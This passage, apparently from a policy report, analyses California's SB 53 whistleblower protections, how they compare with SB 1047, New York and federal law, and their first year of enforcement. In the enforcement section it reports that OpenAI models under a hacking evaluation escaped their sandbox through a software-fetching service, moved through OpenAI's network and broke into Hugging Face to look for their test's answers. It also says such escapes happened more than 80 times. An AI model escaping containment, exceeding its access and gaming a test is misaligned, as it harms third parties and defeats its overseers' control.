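| Breach of the safety or transparency rules, with no harm or imminent threat | No set fine, but the Attorney General could seek a court order or damages | Up to $1 million, for large developers |
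| Breach that causes harm or an imminent threat | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training computing power, then up to 30 percent | Up to $1 million, for large developers |

The fine for retaliation was small in both bills, so the veto made little difference to it. A worker's lawsuit is the greater financial threat to a company. An employee who loses unvested shares in a leading AI company might claim millions of dollars, and a trial could make public the concerns the company wanted to keep private.

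### Enforcement in SB 53's first year

No retaliation suit under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Some disputes may have ended in private settlements, and the Attorney General's first yearly summary of whistleblower reports is not due until 2027.

The closest case is Devin Kim's suit against xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, filed in a California court on 9 June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba rejected the safety measures he wanted for the chatbot Grok. He says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. Neither company immediately commented.

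Kim lost his job months before SB 53 took effect, so older law will probably decide the case. He argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", including the spread of weapons of mass destruction. If the danger was grave enough for SB 53, a covered employee fired today for the same warning would not have to tie it to illegal conduct.

In an early accusation under SB 53, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

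The events of July 2026 tested the law's reporting rules more severely. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models were in a closed test environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They had reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test.

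The state says about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI's models escaped its control and attacked another company, but the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). There were no reported deaths or injuries, and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that overstates the exclusion. It covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking.

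The law could still have protected a covered employee who raised concerns, even though OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. Someone who noticed before July that agents were getting out of the test environment could have argued that the next escape might do far more damage.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes in the weeks before the attack. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to Xinhua, the state claims that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered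 changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

If Bonta's account is right, insiders could have told his office much of what it struggled to get from the company. The complaint's opening paragraphs quote current and former OpenAI employees who warned of an "irreversible loss of control", but do not mention SB 53 or whistleblowers.

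The caption of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the competition law, along with restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. One maximum fine under SB 53 equals 400 of these penalties, but the state does not have to prove that a critical safety incident occurred to collect them. Four advocacy groups used the same competition law that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They could not have sought SB 53's penalty because only the Attorney General can.

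The nuisance claim may matter more for whistleblowers. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it puts the public and critical infrastructure at risk. If the court agrees, the Attorney General could act on an employee's warning about dangerous conduct even if no AI statute forbids it.

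## How far the protections are SB 1047's legacy

Whistleblower protection is one of four main parts of SB 1047 that returned in SB 53, along with published safety protocols, incident reports to the state, and CalCompute. Four others did not, including the duty of reasonable care on which much of the vetoed bill depended.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

| Main part of SB 1047 | What became of it in SB 53 |
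|---|---|
| Duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | No duty, only a finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" |
| Ability to shut models down promptly | Dropped |
| Yearly audit by an outside firm | Dropped, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments |
| Checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model | Dropped |
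| Published safety protocol | Kept as the frontier AI framework, for large developers only |
| Incident reports to the Attorney General within 72 hours | Kept, but the reports go to OES within 15 days, and most incidents count only after harm |
| CalCompute | Kept as a plan that depends on state funding |
| Whistleblower protection | Kept for fewer workers and fewer dangers, but with better terms for a worker who sues |

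SB 53 dropped the duty of care, and its version of the safety protocol is much weaker as a result. SB 1047 would have required each protocol to set out protections that, if they worked, would satisfy that duty. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it approaches ten topics, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and securing model weights, and then to follow that description, so a company can comply even if it sets itself a low standard.

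SB 53 also narrowed incident reporting. SB 1047 covered any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", such as when a model acted on its own or the developer's controls failed, even if nobody was hurt. A late amendment to SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm (California Assembly, 2025).

In November 2025, Wiener said he had no plans to update SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press. By September 2026, after the state had concluded that OpenAI did not have to report its models' attack on Hugging Face, he was saying that Newsom should have kept the original bill, Pho reported. He has a good case on incident reporting. OpenAI's agents had acted on their own and its controls had failed, so the main question under SB 1047 would have been whether the attack made a critical harm more likely.

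The best argument for calling whistleblower protection SB 1047's legacy is that Wiener included it in SB 53's first drafts, along with CalCompute. Safety protocols and incident reports returned only later, on the expert group's advice. CalCompute is still a plan that depends on a budget appropriation, and its planning consortium has until 1 January 2027 to report. Whistleblower protection is therefore the only part that came straight from SB 1047 and already binds companies.

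But SB 53's safety protocols and incident reports also owe something to SB 1047, if less directly, since the expert group recommended most of what Newsom had vetoed, as the Public Press points out. Lawfare listed the whistleblower rules as just one of SB 53's four emphases, alongside transparency, public infrastructure and adaptive oversight.

SB 53 also relies more heavily on insiders to report dangers than SB 1047 would have, while protecting fewer of them. The vetoed bill would have given the state several other ways to learn about a dangerous model, including an auditor's yearly report and a compliance statement signed by a senior officer. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that SB 53 leaves only insiders to report concrete catastrophic risks from models already in public use. A developer must assess those risks, they write, but it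 need not report the specifics, update the assessment when it discovers a new risk, or act before harm occurs. This is slightly overstated, because a developer must report some cases of a model deceiving it even if nobody has been hurt.

### How new the protection was

Wiener told the Public Press that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect people who report "a safety practice that may not violate the law." He called this "a very bold new step in whistleblower protections."

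Protection for reporting a serious hazard that breaks no existing rule was new for California's AI companies. It probably matters more to their workers than it would in an older industry, where a serious hazard is more likely to break a rule.

Wiener's SB 1047 already included protection for workers who report dangers that break no law, and the Public Press found the same idea in existing federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways. California's health care law also protects patients and workers who report unsafe conditions, whether or not those conditions break a law.

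The closest comparison is New York's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe that something poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." SB 53 uses nearly the same phrase, with "substantial" and "specific" reversed, but adds that the danger must result from a catastrophic risk.

Tech Policy Press compares SB 53 with two federal laws on financial misconduct. The Dodd-Frank Act has no monetary threshold for protection against retaliation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who take their concerns to members of Congress, which SB 53 may not do. It also lists what a worker can win, including back pay with interest and reinstatement at the same seniority, while SB 53 leaves most of these remedies to the courts.

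So Wiener was right that SB 53 filled a gap, but other legislatures had filled similar gaps on more generous terms.

### Whether the state can repair the law

Sophie Luskin, the Princeton researcher who wrote the Tech Policy Press article, gives the harshest assessment, calling SB 53 "all but unusable for whistleblowers." She mainly objects that its many qualifications give a company's lawyers too much to contest. SB 53 also does not stop a company from sending a dispute to private arbitration, where the public would probably learn little about it.

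Luskin adds that employees in California can already sue under judge-made common law if an employer fires them for a reason that violates public policy. She thinks such a suit could be easier than one under SB 53. If she is right, the statute adds less than it appears to, but workers outside its definition are also less exposed than her verdict suggests. A fired employee would still have to identify the public policy that the firing violated. SB 53 might help with that, since the legislature called whistleblower protections a key instrument of transparency in the bill's findings.

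The Public Press similarly concludes that SB 53 offers less protection than SB 1047 or the expert group's advice "on every measure". That is fair for the range of workers and dangers covered, but wrong about lawsuits, where SB 53 gives workers better terms, and about the expert group, which had left the question of contractors open. Luskin and the Public Press both mistakenly treat the critical safety incidents as a list of what workers may report.

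Abra Ganz, who researches AI whistleblowing at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, and Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, are more hopeful. They agree that the text falls short, and they particularly regret the late removal of protections for outside evaluators. A non-disclosure agreement can now stop these evaluators from warning a regulator or even the developer's own board. But Ganz and Koch think California could repair much of the damage by how it carries out the law. The Attorney General could set up secure and anonymous reporting channels, adopt strong confidentiality policies and commit to answering reports quickly. Like LawAI, they want the state to build up its technical expertise.

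Workers seem to doubt that the government is ready. Koch's organisation surveyed employees of frontier laboratories, and every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not give the number of respondents, and people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be unusually worried. Ganz and Koch suggest that Americans might take their concerns to the European Union's AI Office, which has opened its own reporting channel. Section 1107.1 would not protect them, because it does not cover reports to foreign regulators.

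The Attorney General could make most of these improvements without a new law. Ganz and Koch's other proposal is harder to reconcile with the statute. They say OES can specify the details of the risk assessments that companies must carry out, so that the companies have to report the dangers themselves. SB 53 tells OES to create a way for large developers to submit summaries of their assessments, but it does not expressly let the office decide what an assessment must contain. It specifically authorises OES to adopt regulations only to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

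Better administration also cannot change who has protection. The Attorney General could publish a broad reading of "covered employee", which might reassure some workers, but a judge would not have to follow it. Lowering the threshold of 50 people or restoring protection for all contractors would require legislation.

### What other lawmakers copied

When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Other states seem more interested in its safety frameworks than in its whistleblower rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish such frameworks, and cites bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) credit SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois in *Trust but Verify*,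 a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law. Outside California, then, the safety protocol has a better claim than the whistleblower protections to be SB 1047's main legacy.

New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 that was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because it would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the entire bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. The Public Press reports that the sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, resisted and kept stronger provisions on accountability and liability. Hochul signed the act in December 2025.

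New York relies on its existing law instead of copying the whistleblower clause, and employees there probably have better protection as a result. For example, an engineer outside the safety team who fears a serious danger that breaks no law can use New York's general law, but probably has no protection in California.

Senator Grassley proposed the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Tech Policy Press, the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a possible AI security vulnerability or violation, as long as they act in good faith. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, and it would void agreements that force workers into arbitration. It is therefore closer to SB 1047's clause than to SB 53's, and it goes further than both by covering contractors whose work is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

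Wiener, who won Nancy Pelosi's former House seat in November 2026, may get to vote on such a bill. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that he supported federal AI measures including whistleblower protections, testing, audits and a "kill switch" to shut down a dangerous model. He had hoped Congress would act decisively before the end of the year but no longer expected it to.

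### The return of audits and the kill switch

By then, California was reconsidering some of what it had dropped. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

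On 18 September he went further. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told the Government Operations Agency to advise on at least four possible changes to state law:

- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories
- having outsiders verify the safety documents that companies file
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models
- expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more losses of control

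In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) observed that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. It did not mention whistleblowers.

The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) highlights four measures: baseline standards for all AI developers, continuing outside oversight, a state power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor. None of these four concerns whistleblowers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

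These changes could still help whistleblowers indirectly. Each new safety rule would give employees, but not independent contractors, another kind of violation to report under section 1102.5. A product engineer who now has to stay quiet about a lawful danger could report it if a state standard prohibited it.

Expanding the definition of a critical safety incident might not protect more employees. Newsom's order concerns the incidents that companies must report, so the group of covered employees would stay the same unless the Legislature also amended the Labor Code's separate definition.

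### Whether federal law could override the protections

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). The Public Press reports that the order also threatened to withhold federal money for high-speed internet from states that did not comply. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court to strike it down.

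The whistleblower rules might remain in force even if a court struck down the TFAIA, because SB 53 provides that if one part is invalid, the rest still applies. A covered employee's right to report a catastrophic danger does not depend on the TFAIA's duties, although the Labor Code takes its definition of a frontier developer from the TFAIA. Other employees would lose more, since breaches of the TFAIA are the main thing SB 53 allows them to report.

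Congress could do more damage to these protections, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Ganz and Koch warn that a federal moratorium on state AI laws would take away insiders' ability to speak up. The effect would depend on the moratorium's wording. If it covered only laws that specifically regulate AI, it might block section 1107.1 but leave section 1102.5 and New York's whistleblower law in place, because those apply to employers in every industry. New York's choice to rely on its general law could then prove safer.

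Congress might instead turn SB 53 into a national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law is too weak for that role, partly because it gives no agency the power to set binding safety standards and is hard to update. If the national version also replaced state whistleblower protections, workers in New York could end up with a narrower law than they have now. Newsom has asked Congress to treat California's framework as a floor, which would let other states keep stronger rules.
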